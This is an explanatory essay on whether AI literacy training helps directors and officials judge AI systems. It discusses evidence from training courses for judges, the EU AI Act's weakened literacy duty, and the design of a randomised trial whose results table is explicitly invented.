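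Managers who watched the video about jobs saw more risks and fewer benefits in AI, and Merritt and colleagues estimate that these two changes contributed about equally to the drop. An AI safety course could have the same effect. If it opens with a frightening account of how AI could help someone make a biological weapon, directors may later reject a harmless refund agent. They would look more cautious without being any better at telling a dangerous system from a safe one.

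The managers answered minutes after watching the video, and nobody checked what they later did at work. They were members of a paid online survey panel, and some supervised only one employee. The experiment is good evidence that a short video can change what managers say they intend to do, but it does not show that the change lasts.

### Who writes the course?

The most influential course of this kind may be a two-week economics programme for US judges, which the legal scholar Henry Manne ran from 1976. Businesses and conservative foundations partly funded it, and almost half of all federal judges eventually attended. *Ideas Have Consequences*, by the economists Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, compares how judges ruled before and after they attended.

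After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and ruled more conservatively in economic cases. They also ruled against regulatory agencies more often and gave longer criminal sentences. Mehmood and colleagues, including Chen, cite this research as showing that economics training explains up to 30% of the recent shift towards economic conservatism among American judges.

Judges chose whether to attend, so this is weaker evidence that the course caused the change than a lottery would give. But comparing each judge with his or her own earlier record removes many of the differences between judges. The direction of the change also doesn't necessarily mean that the course misled anyone, because economics teaches that regulation has costs, and some judges may have paid too little attention to them before. Without an agreed list of correct rulings, nobody can tell how much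 of the shift was improvement and how much was bias.

Kayani (2026), a more recent study of economics training for Pakistani judges, does use a standard for good judgement. It found that a short course improved a measure of judicial rationality in at least one of its statistical models. If that result depends on the choice of model, it does not settle whether such courses work.

Anyone who commissions an AI course should expect the views of the people who write it to influence those who take it. AI developers have the expertise and money to teach directors and officials, and an obvious interest in how they decide. A developer's course could be entirely accurate but spend five hours on what models can do and ten minutes on how tests of them go wrong. Campaigners for a pause in AI development could just as easily slant a course the other way by choosing only alarming examples.

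A company could ask a developer's scientist and a critic to write the course together and mark the passages where they disagree. It should also find out who paid for the course. But the best protection against bias would be to test directors who have taken the course on a mix of cases, some that they should approve and some that they should refuse. A course that led directors to approve everything, or refuse everything, would then do badly whichever side had written it.

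### The European Union's AI literacy duty

European law requires many organisations to act on AI literacy, but the duty became weaker in 2026. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to companies and public bodies that provide AI systems or use them in their work. It used to require them to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. An amendment, which CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, replaced that wording. The new rules took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026) by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

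Osborne Clarke's comparison of the two texts, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that organisations now have to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and that the law states they do not have to guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. They must still consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. The European Commission has to publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives has to recommend common objectives.

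A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this a binding obligation of means, so an organisation must make an effort but need not achieve a result. The obligation was a compromise between member state governments, which wanted the measures to be voluntary, and the European Parliament, which wanted stricter wording.

Under the earlier wording, the Commission advised organisations to keep records of what they had done but did not require an outside certificate, the National Law Review reported. An organisation could keep such records even if nobody learned anything from its course. The Commission expected enforcement to begin in August 2026, with each country setting its own penalties.

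The duty is also poorly suited to boards. Article 4 covers staff and other people who deal with the operation and use of AI systems on the organisation's behalf. This clearly includes call-centre workers who supervise a refund agent, but it may not include a non-executive director who votes to buy the agent and never uses it. Yet the act defines AI literacy partly as the understanding needed for "an informed deployment of AI systems", which seems to describe what directors need before such a vote. A regulator's staff are covered when they use AI at work, but Article 4 does not require them to understand the models they regulate.

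### A trial that would answer the question for AI

A trial for AI could borrow much of its design from the one in Pakistan. Researchers would recruit directors, procurement officials and legislative staff and randomly assign them to four groups. The first would take a course on judging AI evidence. The second would take an equally demanding course on an unrelated subject, such as executive pay. The third and fourth would also take the unrelated course, but when they later made decisions about AI systems, the third would get a one-page list of questions to ask and the fourth would get a short report on each system from an independent assessor. The trial could then show whether training works better than a checklist or an independent assessment.

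Six months later, everyone would receive papers on 12 AI systems that had already been in use for at least a year, with company and product names removed. In six cases, harm would have stayed within a limit the researchers had set beforehand, and in the other six it would have exceeded that limit. Every paper would include a recommendation from management to approve the system, as real board papers usually do. The course writers would not help choose the cases, so they could not teach participants the answers.

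The researchers would have to score approvals of safe and unsafe systems separately. The table shows four invented results.

| What participants learned | Safe systems approved (of 6) | Unsafe systems approved (of 6) | Correct decisions (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant to AI | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| To be suspicious | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| To be enthusiastic | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| To judge evidence | 5 | 1 | 10 |

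People who took the course that taught suspicion did not make more correct decisions than people who had learned nothing about AI, because they rejected safe systems that could have helped customers as well as unsafe ones. If the researchers counted only the unsafe systems that people approved, this course would look as good as the one that taught judgement.

A moderately sized trial could be enough. If participants' scores typically varied by about two cases out of 12, the researchers would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of one correct decision, and about 250 per group to detect a gain of half a decision. They would need more people if they trained whole boards together, since directors on the same board tend to think alike.

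Participants know that nobody will get hurt in an exercise, so the researchers should also follow real purchases. Governments could do this fairly cheaply when they introduce compulsory training. A 2022 US law requires AI training for federal staff involved in buying technology, and requires the government to track participation and collect feedback. An agency that cannot train everyone at once could use a lottery to decide who goes first, much as some applicants to the UK's evaluation course had to wait. Researchers could then compare the contracts each group signed over the next year, checking whether the buyers had set a limit on failures, run their own tests and required new tests when the vendor changed the model.

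Neither method would work directly for the rarest and worst harms, because researchers cannot collect six AI systems that caused a catastrophe. They could instead give participants safety cases for highly capable models, plant a serious error in some of them, and see who refused to approve the flawed ones. The directors whose decisions matter most would still be hard to study, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and their combined directors would not fill one group in the trial.
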